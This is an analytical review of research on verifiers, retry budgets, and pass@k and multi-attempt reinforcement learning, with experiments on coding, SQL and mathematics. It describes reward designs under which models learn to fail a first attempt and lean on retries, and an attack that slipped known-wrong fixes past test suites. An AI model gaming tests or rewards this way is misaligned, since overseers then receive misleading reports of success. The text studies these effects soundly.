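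Best-of-n has a similar problem because it submits the highest-scoring answer, so its accuracy depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate among the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows that extra samples can help steadily when right answers dominate there and can lower accuracy when wrong answers do, particularly if the scores of wrong answers vary widely. In Iyengar's data, one combined score picked the right answer on the mathematics problems 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same score picked the right answer about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single call to a judge.

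A verifier can also reject right answers, which matters most when the agent has only one attempt. Iyengar tested a language model as a judge of software fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of GitHub issues that people have screened for quality. With one attempt per issue, submitting every fix solved 32.5% of issues, while submitting only the fixes the judge approved solved 25.1%. With four or more attempts, a strict approval threshold worked better because the agent could replace the good fixes the judge rejected. However, the scoring counts wrong and withheld fixes as equally bad, so an operator for whom wrong fixes are worse might prefer to use the judge even with one attempt.

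### Dividing a fixed budget

Operators often have many tasks and a limited budget, so another attempt at one task leaves fewer attempts for the rest. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to use the budget. One is to keep trying each task until the verifier accepts an answer, then move on to the next. The other, called Reset-and-Discard, is to try every task once, remove those that pass, and repeat with the rest.

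Working in rounds provably solves more tasks for the same budget whenever tasks differ in difficulty. A failed attempt is evidence that a task is hard, so an attempt at a fresh task is more likely to succeed. The proof also covers faulty verifiers, as long as the share of right answers they reject and the share of wrong answers they accept add up to less than 1. The table gives the share of HumanEval tasks that Llama 3.1 8B truly solved.

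| Verifier | Average attempts available per task | Finishing each task before the next | Working in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 1 | 9.3% | 63.7% |
| Perfect | 5 | 39.8% | 88.4% |
| Wrong on 8% of right and 8% of wrong answers | 1 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| Wrong on 8% of right and 8% of wrong answers | 5 | 81.3% | 81.5% |

The faulty verifier initially improves the first method. Finishing each task in turn wastes most of the budget on a few very hard tasks, and when the verifier accepts a wrong answer to one of them, the agent can move on to something easier. But the faulty verifier also limits how many problems either method can eventually solve. On a set of school mathematics problems, with a verifier that accepted 25% of wrong answers, both methods levelled off at 90.3%, compared with 99.0% with a perfect verifier. By then the verifier had accepted an answer to every problem,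 so the answers to the other 9.7% were wrong. Meir and colleagues count only true successes and don't penalize wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

An operator can also save by checking less often. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong. A program checked the work at set intervals, and after an error the system rolled back to the last result that had passed. If the probability of an error at each step is ε and a check costs as much as v model calls, checking a chain of n steps after every k steps costs on average

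(n/k) × (k + v) × (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

When a check counts as one model call, this gives about 34 calls for checking every step, 24.4 for checking every fourth step and 38 for checking only at the end. Zhao and colleagues measured 24.2 for every fourth step. When they counted a check as four calls, checking every eight steps gave the lowest total, and at sixteen calls, checking only at the end did. Checking less often did no harm here because the program caught every error and the rollback fully undid it.

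### How often current verifiers are wrong

Whether 2% is realistic depends on the verifier. Gupta and Joshi collected measurements for several types. The last two columns below apply Zhao and colleagues' formulas to a task on which 5% of attempts are right, assuming the measured rates hold for that task.

| Verifier | Wrong answers it accepts | Right answers it rejects | Average attempts until acceptance | Accepted answers that are wrong |
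| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based answer checker, on MATH problems | 0% | 10.4% | 22 | 0% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 20 | 38% |
| A language model as verifier, on MATH problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 3 | 88% |

The worst verifier makes retrying look cheapest, because the log would show a success after about three attempts.

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, for example by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. These errors lead to extra attempts but do little other harm. But the checkers need an answer key, which the shop doesn't have for its delivery code.

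Software tests more often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong fixes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on fixes from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the fixes that had previously passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Deliberate attempts to find gaps in the tests succeed more often when repeated. Gupta and Joshi report an attack that got a known incorrect fix past the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when allowed more attempts.

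Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and did not examine tests written by models, which coding agents now often use to judge their own work. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined such tests on 619 tasks. In the best configuration, the tests reproduced the reported fault on 59.3% of tasks, meaning that they failed on the faulty program and passed on a reference fix. The share fell to 9.2% when the tests also had to accept the other correct fixes and reject the incorrect ones. This standard is strict because the tests must meet all three conditions on the same task, but a retry loop depends on all three.

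These rates depend on which model produces the answers, so they aren't fixed properties of a verifier. In Iyengar's data, HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are more plausible. The finding that weak models have more wrong solutions among those accepted still holds, because weak models make more mistakes. If a model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong solutions, 3% of its accepted solutions are wrong. If another model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong solutions, 12% of its accepted solutions are wrong.

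Iyengar found that resetting the threshold for each model removed the difference for verifiers that give a score. A set of tests that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to reset, so an operator who moves to a stronger model needs to measure the tests again using that model's own mistakes.

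## Training experiments that reward the best of several samples

Several groups have trained models with a reward for the best of several outputs, then measured how often a single output is right.

Suppose a trainer has the shop's coding model write eight versions of the delivery code. An ordinary reward scores each version on whether it passes the tests, which trains the model for pass@1. A pass@8 reward scores the whole group on whether at least one version passes, so the trainer has to divide the credit among the versions. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives each output the difference between the group's reward and what the group would have earned without that output. A version that passes therefore gets all the credit if it is the only one, and none if another also passes, because the group would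 have succeeded without it.

### How the reward weights easy and hard tasks

If each output is right with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected pass@k reward on a task is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, which is called the gradient. Differentiating the formula shows that a task's pass@k gradient is its pass@1 gradient multiplied by

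w(p) = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

The factor (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ is the chance that the other k − 1 outputs all fail, which is the only case where one more right output changes the result. The weight is 1 on every task with pass@1. With pass@8, it is 3.8 at p = 0.1, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and less than a millionth at p = 0.9. It drops below 1 when the model solves a task more than about 26% of the time.

Suppose the model could learn to reread its code before submitting it, and that rereading would raise its success rate on any task by five percentage points.

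| Success rate without and with rereading | Extra pass@1 reward | Extra pass@8 reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% and 15% | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 55% | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 90% and 95% | 0.05 | 0.00000001 |

Pass@8 training rewards rereading three times as much as pass@1 training does on tasks the model usually fails, but almost not at all on tasks it usually solves. It doesn't penalise rereading on these easier tasks, but if the trainer adds a small penalty for long outputs, or if training on other tasks happens to weaken the habit, the model can stop rereading on them with almost no loss of reward.

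### Interference between tasks

A tiny weight explains why a model would stop improving on easy tasks, but not why it would get worse at them. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that the weight w(p) is never negative, so the pass@k and pass@1 gradients never oppose each other on any single task. A small step that raises the chance of at least one success in eight attempts also raises the chance of success on the first attempt. If average first-attempt accuracy falls during such steps, the cause must be interference between tasks.

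Because all tasks share the same parameters, a small change that raises the success rate on one task can lower it on another, which is called negative interference. Barakat and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that chooses between two answers. The model barely distinguishes an easy question from a hard one, but their right answers are opposite. It is right 86% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one. A pass@10 reward gives the hard question a weight of 3.9 in training and the easy one a weight of less than a millionth, so training pushes the model towards the answer that suits the hard question. One training step raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

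For a whole set of tasks, let a(x) measure how far improving on task x also improves average first-attempt accuracy. (It is the inner product of the task's pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient, and is negative if the two conflict.) A small enough pass@k step lowers pass@1 if

E[w(p(x)) · a(x)] < 0

where E is the average over tasks. Without the weights, this average can't be negative. It becomes negative only if the tasks that conflict with the rest have large enough weights, and pass@k gives its largest weights to hard tasks.

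Barakat and colleagues tested this condition on MATH problems with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They kept only the problems that a model almost always or almost never solved. In both models, the average was positive with equal weights and negative with pass@k weights. With pass@k weights, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones for the smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. But leaving out problems of medium difficulty makes a conflict easier to find. They also calculated these gradients for only one layer of each model.

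In a training experiment that avoided both restrictions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct was trained for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested on 500 held-out problems. Over 500 steps, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The pass@1 and pass@8 gradients pointed in slightly similar directions at the start, conflicted by step 125, and conflicted most at the end. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in real training, but it comes from one small model and one value of k. No comparison run was trained for pass@1, so some of the decline in pass@1 could have another cause.

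Their evidence from coding is weaker. Negative interference occurred in 5.6% of HumanEval task pairs with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and in 23.3% of pairs from 60 MBPP tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. In nine of the ten strongest pairs they list, the model already solved both tasks more than two-thirds of the time, and pass@k gives such tasks very little weight. A plot of the HumanEval tasks does show the predicted pattern, with the largest weights on tasks that conflict with the average. But they did not train a coding model for pass@k to see whether its first attempts got worse.

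### Coding models trained for pass@k

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, trained coding models by rewarding the best of several samples. Their method draws n outputs and averages the reward over every possible group of k, so k can be smaller than n. A wrong output therefore gets credit from any group that also contains a right one. In the simplest version, with 16 outputs and k = 8, a wrong output gets 47% as much reward as a right one if only one of the 16 is right. If eight are right, it gets 99.98% as much, so the reward barely favors right outputs over wrong ones on that task.

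They trained on MBPP with 16 outputs per task and tested on HumanEval. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages averaged over three runs.

| Reward used in training | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| pass@2 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| pass@4 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| pass@8 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 76.8 | 79.3 |

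First-attempt accuracy falls as k rises, and most of the loss appears as soon as training rewards the better of two outputs. The standard errors are between 0.7 and 1.0 points, so the 3.8-point gap between the top and bottom rows is unlikely to be due to chance. For Gemma 2 9B, the same change in reward lowered pass@1 from 37.7% to 35.8% and raised pass@16 from 61.0% to 71.9%. Both models also lost a little pass@1 on MATH.

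Whether this loss matters depends on how the operator uses the model. With two attempts and a perfect verifier, the Llama model trained for pass@8 does slightly better than the one trained for pass@1. With one attempt, the pass@8 model makes 3.8 more mistakes per hundred tasks. Those mistakes are harmless in code that a reliable test suite will check, but they matter for the price email, which the shop can send only once.

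The table establishes a trade-off but not its cause. Its figures compare differently trained models with each other, not with the model before training, so the pass@8 model might have improved less on tasks that its reward hardly weights, without any interference. The coding runs also rewarded the share of unit tests passed, whereas the result about single tasks assumes that an output is either right or wrong.

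Tang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, on competition programming problems from CodeContests. After ordinary training, the model solved 26.2% of test problems on the first attempt and 35.1% within ten. After training for pass@8, it solved 20.6% and 41.7%. On TACO, a second set of programming problems, the first-attempt loss was only 0.3 points on both the easy and the hard problems. With PPO, a different training algorithm, the model trained for pass@8 did slightly better on TACO even on first attempts, so the loss is common but does not always occur. Tang and colleagues expect a larger difference between the two kinds of training on datasets where the model solves more of the problems in several of its samples, because the pass@k reward then stops providing a training signal for more of them.

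A model can also lose first-attempt accuracy through specialisation. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) trained five variants of one model together, with each variant contributing one output to a group of five. They rewarded the group's best output, so a variant gained little from solving puzzles the others already solved. On Sudoku, the variants reached a pass@5 of 80.3%, compared with 74.2% for a single model also trained for pass@5. Only 6% of the puzzles were solved by all five variants, while 44% were solved by exactly one. On most of the paper's tasks, a single output from these variants was right less often than one from the single model. The method works well if an operator always uses all five variants and can recognise the right answer, but badly if the operator deploys only one.

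### Training for pass@k first and pass@1 afterwards

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. They trained first with the pass@k reward and then with an ordinary pass@1 reward. The table gives their results on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, as percentages.

| Training | 7B model, pass@1 | 7B model, pass@k | 32B model, pass@1 | 32B model, pass@k |
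| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| pass@1 only | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| pass@k only | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

Both models are versions of Qwen2.5. For the smaller one, the pass@k stage alone gave better first attempts than pass@1 training, and the two stages together more than doubled pass@1. For the larger one, the pass@k stage lowered first-attempt accuracy by 0.7 points, and the second stage raised it by more than that. A model that also handles images followed the same pattern as the larger one on two sets of reasoning tasks, with average first-attempt scores of 63.7% after pass@1 training, 63.0% after pass@k training and 64.4% after both stages.

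Much of the smaller model's gain came from puzzles it could rarely solve after pass@1 training. On cryptographic puzzles, it solved 1.2% after pass@1 training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both. The larger model solved 95.8% of the same puzzles after pass@1 training alone, so it had much less to gain from the extra stage. The two-stage models presumably also had more training in total, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in related runs performance levelled off under pass@1 training and kept improving under pass@k training.

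Walder and Karkhanis report a milder version of the same effect. They trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model did no worse on the first attempt than a model trained for pass@1 throughout, and it did better when given more than one attempt. So rewarding the best of several outputs early in training need not make the finished model's first attempts worse.

### Exploration as the explanation

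Ordinary training makes the model's existing successful methods more likely, which leaves it fewer chances to find a better one. Chen and colleagues argue that a pass@k reward avoids this by leaving room for failed attempts. In their runs, the model's wrong answers stayed similar to one another under pass@1 training but became more varied under pass@k training. Output entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are, fell to a low level under pass@1 training and stayed fairly high under pass@k training.

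Random variety did not have the same effect as pass@k training. Rewarding 10%, 30% or 50% of the wrong answers at random worsened both pass@1 and pass@k, and a direct bonus for entropy either did less well than pass@k training or made the model collapse. The researchers attribute the benefit of pass@k training partly to the lower weight it gives tasks as they become easier. In pass@1 training, the total size of the updates is greatest for tasks the model solves half the time, and in pass@8 training for those it solves a quarter of the time. Removing the updates for easy tasks altogether only delayed the plateau, whereas reducing them gradually as the success rate rose let the model keep improving. The lower weight on easy tasks, which removes the reward for rereading easy code, may therefore also be what lets a model learn harder tasks.

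The most striking evidence for exploration comes from a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Walder and Karkhanis found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 3.3% of held-out puzzles on the first attempt after ordinary training, and 29.7% after training with a pass@8 reward, which disregards failed attempts. During training, the model with the ordinary reward found a right answer at least once for 22% of the training puzzles, and the model with the pass@8 reward did so for 89%.

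In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) got a different result on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems that it almost never solved, even with many attempts. Rewarding pass@k did not make more of these problems solvable, and larger values of k did worse than pass@1. When every output in a group is wrong, multiplying the gradient by eight has no effect. The researchers think pass@k training mainly keeps a model from narrowing its outputs too far on problems it can already solve. It did help to give the model the opening of a human-written solution and let it continue from there.

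These findings are compatible if pass@k training can amplify rare successes but can't produce the first one. That would explain why there was a large gain on ARC-AGI-1, where even the ordinary model sometimes succeeded, but not in Qu and colleagues' experiment. They also found that interference can work in the other direction. In ordinary training, the model solved fewer hard problems when easy ones were mixed in than when it trained on the hard ones alone.

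A reward can favour hard tasks while still encouraging improvement on easy ones. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train models to maximise the average logarithm of p, the probability of success on a task. This gives each task a weight of 1/p, which is 10 at p = 0.1 and still 1.1 at p = 0.9. With a limited number of outputs, the method approximates this objective by averaging over only the successful ones. They report that it matched or beat standard methods on every model and task they tried. Under this objective, a habit of rereading that raises success from 90% to 95% would receive slightly more reward than under ordinary training. Encouraging exploration therefore doesn't require the near-zero weight that pass@k gives easy tasks.

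### First-attempt accuracy as a proxy for checking

These experiments all measured whether answers were right, and none counted how often the model checked its work. Getting an answer right depends on the model's method as well as on whether it looks for errors. For example, the smaller model's rise from 1.2% to 96.9% on cryptographic puzzles looks much more like learning a method than learning to check.

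First-attempt accuracy can also fall while checking stays the same. Suppose a model has checked a problem as well as it can and is left with two possible answers, A with a 60% chance of being right and B with 40%. If it always answers A, its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 60%. If it picks A or B at random each time, its pass@1 falls to 50% and its pass@8 rises to 99.6%. Training on pass@8 therefore rewards the model for varying its answers. In Barakat and colleagues' terms, the problems where A is right interfere with the ones where B is right, because the model can't tell them apart. The greater variety of answers after pass@k training is at least as consistent with this explanation as with carelessness.

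When outputs get graded scores, rewarding the best of several can encourage risk even on a single task. Suppose a cautious edit to the delivery code always scores 0.8 for speed, while a complete rewrite scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise breaks the code, scoring 0. The cautious edit has the higher average score, 0.8 against 0.3. If only the best of eight samples counts, the rewrite has the higher expected score, 0.94 against 0.8. Walder and Karkhanis show the same effect with a reward that rises up to a limit and drops to zero beyond it. As the number of samples, k, increases, the best policy aims closer to the limit and exceeds it more often. This is closer to the original worry about retries, but it still concerns how much risk the model takes rather than how much it checks.

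For an operator who can use only one output, the extra mistakes do the same harm whatever caused them. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because telling a model to check more will not help if it already checks and then guesses. An experiment could distinguish the two causes by recording how often models reread or test their work before submitting it. If the pass@k weight discourages checking, a model trained for pass@8 should check less than one trained for pass@1 on tasks it usually solves, but not on tasks it usually fails. If the pass@8 model is only spreading its guesses, the two models should check about equally on both kinds of task.

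## Training experiments with several attempts in a row

In pass@k training, the outputs are independent, so the model has nothing to distinguish a first attempt from a later one. Other experiments train a model on attempts in sequence. When a checker rejects an answer, the model tries again with the failed attempt in its context. The prompt may also state how many attempts remain. Such a model could learn to make a quick first attempt and put more effort into the second, so these experiments are closer to the original worry about retries.

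### How much a right first attempt is worth

Suppose the shop's model writes a database query to list last month's orders by region, and gets one retry if the query is wrong. Let p₁ be the chance that the first query is right, and p₂ the chance that the second is right after a failed first one. The trainer pays 1 for a right first query and γ for a right second one, where γ is at most 1. The expected reward is

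p₁ + γ(1 − p₁)p₂

If p₂ stays the same, a small gain in p₁ raises the reward by that gain multiplied by

1 − γp₂

With only one attempt, the multiplier would be 1. The amount subtracted, γp₂, is the reward the model would have got from the retry anyway.

| Chance that the retry succeeds (p₂) | Multiplier without decay (γ = 1) | Multiplier with γ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
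| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Suppose rereading the query raises first-attempt success by five percentage points, and training subtracts 0.01 from the reward for the extra length. If retries succeed 90% of the time, rereading adds only 0.005 to the reward when there is no decay, so training discourages it. With γ = 0.5, it adds 0.0275, so training encourages it. If retries succeed only 10% of the time, rereading adds 0.045 even without decay. This is the earlier decision rule in different units, with 1 − γp₂ as the reward lost to an uncaught error.

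More attempts weaken the incentive to verify further. With four attempts and a 60% chance of success on each retry, the multiplier is 0.06 without decay and 0.63 with γ = 0.5.

But the multiplier is never negative, so an undecayed retry slows the improvement of first attempts without, by itself, making them worse than they were before training. They could get worse if training on second attempts changed the model's parameters in a way that harmed first attempts, as one task can interfere with another in pass@k training, or if p₂ depends on what the model tries first.

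For example, a serious first query might be right 40% of the time, with a 50% chance of success on the retry. An exploratory query that only checks what the tables contain is never right, but it might raise the chance of success on the retry to 90%. Without decay, the average reward is 0.9 for exploring first and 0.7 for the serious query, so the model learns to fail first. With γ = 0.5, exploring first gets 0.45 and the serious query gets 0.55. If the query only reads data, failing first is a sensible way to check and does the shop no harm. It becomes a problem if the shop later uses the same model for a task that allows only one attempt.

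### Database queries with a diagnosis after each failure

The largest reported effect of per-turn decay comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-SQL*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The model had up to four turns per question. After each wrong query, a program compared it with the correct one and reported the type of mistake to the model, such as a missing link between two tables or a wrong filter. The task ended as soon as a query returned the right result, and each additional turn halved the reward for a correct answer.

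They then tested the model on a single turn without any diagnosis and took a majority vote over eight samples. The table gives the percentage of correct results on two collections of database questions, BIRD and Spider.

| Training | BIRD | Spider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.3 | 79.7 |
| One attempt | 61.2 | 84.8 |
| Up to four attempts, γ = 0.5 | 64.3 | 87.1 |
| Up to four attempts, γ = 1 | 47.5 | 61.3 |

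When decay was used, the model trained with extra attempts had better single-turn results than ordinary training produced, but without decay it ended up worse than before training. On a stricter version of the Spider test, which runs each query on several databases to catch lucky matches, the model scored 80.9% with decay, 56.5% without it and 73.8% before training. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain drops of 17 and 26 points.

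The training curves fit the worry about retries. Without decay, the total reward kept rising while the average number of turns first fell and then climbed back to a high level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model came to rely on the diagnosis and lost some of its ability to write a correct query on the first try. The majority-vote result also makes it less likely that the model was only varying its guesses, as a model trained for pass@k might. Voting over eight samples would have recovered much of the accuracy lost to random variation, so the model's most common query was probably wrong more often.

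Multi-attempt training also taught the model something it could use without the diagnosis. In its first queries on Spider, the average rate of four kinds of structural mismatch with the correct query fell from 34.6% before training to 29.0% after training with decay. (The single-attempt run lacked the diagnosis and part of the reward as well as the retries, so it can't show which of them caused the improvement.)

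### A reward that favours failing first

The derivation predicts that undecayed retries slow improvement, but the model got worse than it was before training. The published reward suggests an additional cause. It adds up four parts:

- 0.5 for the right format.
- 0.5 if the first and last queries both run, or 0.25 if only the last one does. If the first runs and the last doesn't, the model loses 0.25.
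- 2 for a right result, multiplied by γ for each turn after the first.
- A payment for improvement. Let Δ be the gain in similarity to the correct query between the first query and the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gets Δ if this is positive and loses 0.25 otherwise.

If the first query is right, it is also the last, so Δ is 0 and the model loses 0.25 for not improving on a right answer. If the training code follows the published equations and Δ is positive whenever the model repairs a failure, the total rewards are as follows.

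| Course of the task | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First query right | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| First query runs but is wrong, second right | 2 + Δ | 3 + Δ |
| First query doesn't run, second right | 1.75 + Δ | 2.75 + Δ |
| First query runs but is wrong, fourth right | 1.25 + Δ | 3 + Δ |

Without decay, every repaired failure in the table gets a higher reward than a correct first query. Suppose a wrong first query still runs, a successful repair has Δ = 0.3, and an unsuccessful one brings no improvement. The model then gets a reward of 3.3 if the repair succeeds and 0.75 if it doesn't. Failing first gives a higher average reward once repairs succeed more than 78% of the time, which may not be hard with a diagnosis based on the correct query.

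Suppose that, in a group of eight attempts at the same question, some get the first query right and receive a reward of 2.75, while the rest need a repair and receive 3.3. The attempts with a correct first query receive less than the group's average, so training makes correct first queries rarer. That would explain a fall in first-query accuracy below the untrained model's level.

With γ = 0.5, the same repaired failure scores only 2.3. A repair on the second turn can still score higher than a correct first query, but only if Δ is above 0.75, which would require a first query very unlike the correct one. Decay may have prevented harm that the improvement reward would otherwise have caused.

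The comparison shows that this particular reward function needs decay. It doesn't show how much harm retries do with neither decay nor a reward for improvement, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model with that combination. Their single-attempt run dropped the reward for improvement, but it also dropped the retries.

### Retries after a bare "wrong"

In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) found no such collapse. They trained Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B on 8,000 mathematics questions, allowing a random number of attempts, from one to five, on each. The prompt gave the number of attempts. After a wrong answer, the model was told only that the answer was wrong and how many attempts it had left. A comparison model trained on the same questions with one attempt each. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy when allowed a single attempt.

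| Test | Trained with up to five attempts | Trained with one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Minerva Math | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.9 | 37.5 |
| Average | 45.4 | 43.5 |

The higher average is weak evidence that retries help first attempts. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and the AMC set 40, so the gains on the two sets amount to six questions in total, while the two-point loss on MATH500 amounts to ten. If every question counted equally, the multi-attempt model would score lower. Still, no score fell by anything close to 17 or 26 points.

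The derivation offers a reason. When Chung and colleagues allowed a second attempt, the multi-attempt model's average accuracy rose from 45.6% to 52.5%, so it corrected about 13% of its first-attempt failures. At p₂ = 0.13, the multiplier is 0.87 even without decay, which means almost all the incentive to get the first answer right remains.

It is also unclear whether their retries carried a penalty. They write that they didn't discount later attempts, so that the model could explore without a penalty. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one in the proper format lost 0.5. But their training objective adds up the rewards of all attempts. If the code does the same, the model earns a total of 1 for solving a task on the first attempt, 0.5 on the second and 0 on the third, which is a steeper drop than halving the reward each time. If the code instead gives one reward for the whole exchange, retries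 carry no penalty.

The random number of attempts could matter too. On a fifth of the training questions, the prompt offered only one attempt. The model could have learned to be careful only when offered one attempt, which is also how the researchers tested it. A direct test would compare the same model's first answers when the prompt offers one attempt and when it offers five. Chung and colleagues report accuracy after all the permitted attempts, which doesn't show how accurate the first answers were when the prompt offered more than one.

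In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their models equally little help after a wrong answer, with a prompt that only told them to try again. The models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with one, five or ten turns. All three versions had similar accuracy in tests with one turn, but in tests with five turns, training on several turns raised the success rate by up to 14% compared with training on one.

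The standard reward in these experiments already included decay, so similar first attempts don't show that retries without decay are harmless. A separate comparison tested the decay itself, using one reward that halved with each turn, one that fell by 0.2 per turn, and one that stayed constant. All three led to similar success rates, but the halving reward cut the average number of answers per problem by about 10%. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model reflected more before answering. That is possible, but the number of answers doesn't measure reflection, and a model that recovered faster after a failure would also have given fewer.

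They also found that after ordinary single-attempt training, the model gave the same answer five times in about 70% of the cases where it failed on all five turns. An operator who plans to use retries therefore has some reason to train with them.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, got the opposite result with the same 3-billion-parameter model and nearly the same feedback. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and trained models with either one turn or several. The models were about equally accurate when tested with eight turns, but the one trained with several turns did clearly worse on single-turn answers.

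(Their single-turn test counted a problem as solved if any of eight independent answers was right. But they set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. A model then gives nearly the same answer every time, so the test comes close to measuring first-attempt accuracy.)

This is the clearest evidence for the worry that easy retries weaken the incentive to verify before acting. With extra turns, the model didn't solve more problems in the end and got fewer right on the first try, even though the reward included no bonus for improving between attempts. In one version, the reward for a correct answer fell to 0.63 on the second turn and 0.5 on the third, and first-try accuracy dropped less, as the derivation predicts. These results come from only one small model on one set of fairly easy problems.

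### Self-correction without being told of a mistake

An older line of research asks a model to improve its answer without telling it whether the answer was wrong. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded only the second of two attempts. Both attempts improved together, although this reward might be expected to make first attempts careless. The model learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged on the second attempt.

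The difference is that the model gets no new information between the two attempts. It can do equally well on the training problems by correcting a bad first answer or by giving a good one and repeating it, and in practice it learned to repeat. The derivation also changes, because a model that doesn't know whether it was right may spoil a right answer. If it does so with probability b, accuracy on the second attempt is

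p₁(1 − b) + (1 − p₁)p₂

and a gain in p₁ is multiplied by 1 − b − p₂. For a model that always repeats its answer, b and p₂ are both 0, so the multiplier is 1. A reward for the second attempt alone then trains the first attempt as strongly as a direct reward would.

Kumar and colleagues developed a two-stage method called SCoRe to teach the model to correct real mistakes. In the first stage, they rewarded the second attempt and penalised the model if its first attempts moved away from the original model's. In the second stage, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with an equally large penalty for the reverse. The table gives accuracy in percent for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval.

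| Training | MATH, first attempt | MATH, second attempt | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 64.6 |

On MATH, SCoRe's first attempts were 1.8 percentage points less accurate than those of the model trained on single attempts, a difference of nine problems out of 500. On HumanEval, they were 1.3 points less accurate than the untrained model's, or about two problems. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the second attempts improved much more.

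SCoRe's bonus for the second attempt was ten times the change in score from the first. If the trainer had credited both attempts with the total reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one would have earned 11, and two right answers only 2. The database reward had a milder form of this flaw. But Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own reward, so the bonus never rewarded a wrong first answer. Removing the bonus left first-attempt accuracy at 60.0% but lowered second-attempt accuracy from 64.4% to 62.6%. These results support the suspicion about the database experiment only indirectly, because the models and tasks differ.

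Later work has mostly confirmed that training on two attempts need not harm the first. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer each MATH problem twice without help. Its first answers were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 61.6% after single-attempt training. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 33.3% and 32.4%. The model also soon changed fewer and fewer of its answers, the same collapse that Kumar's group described.

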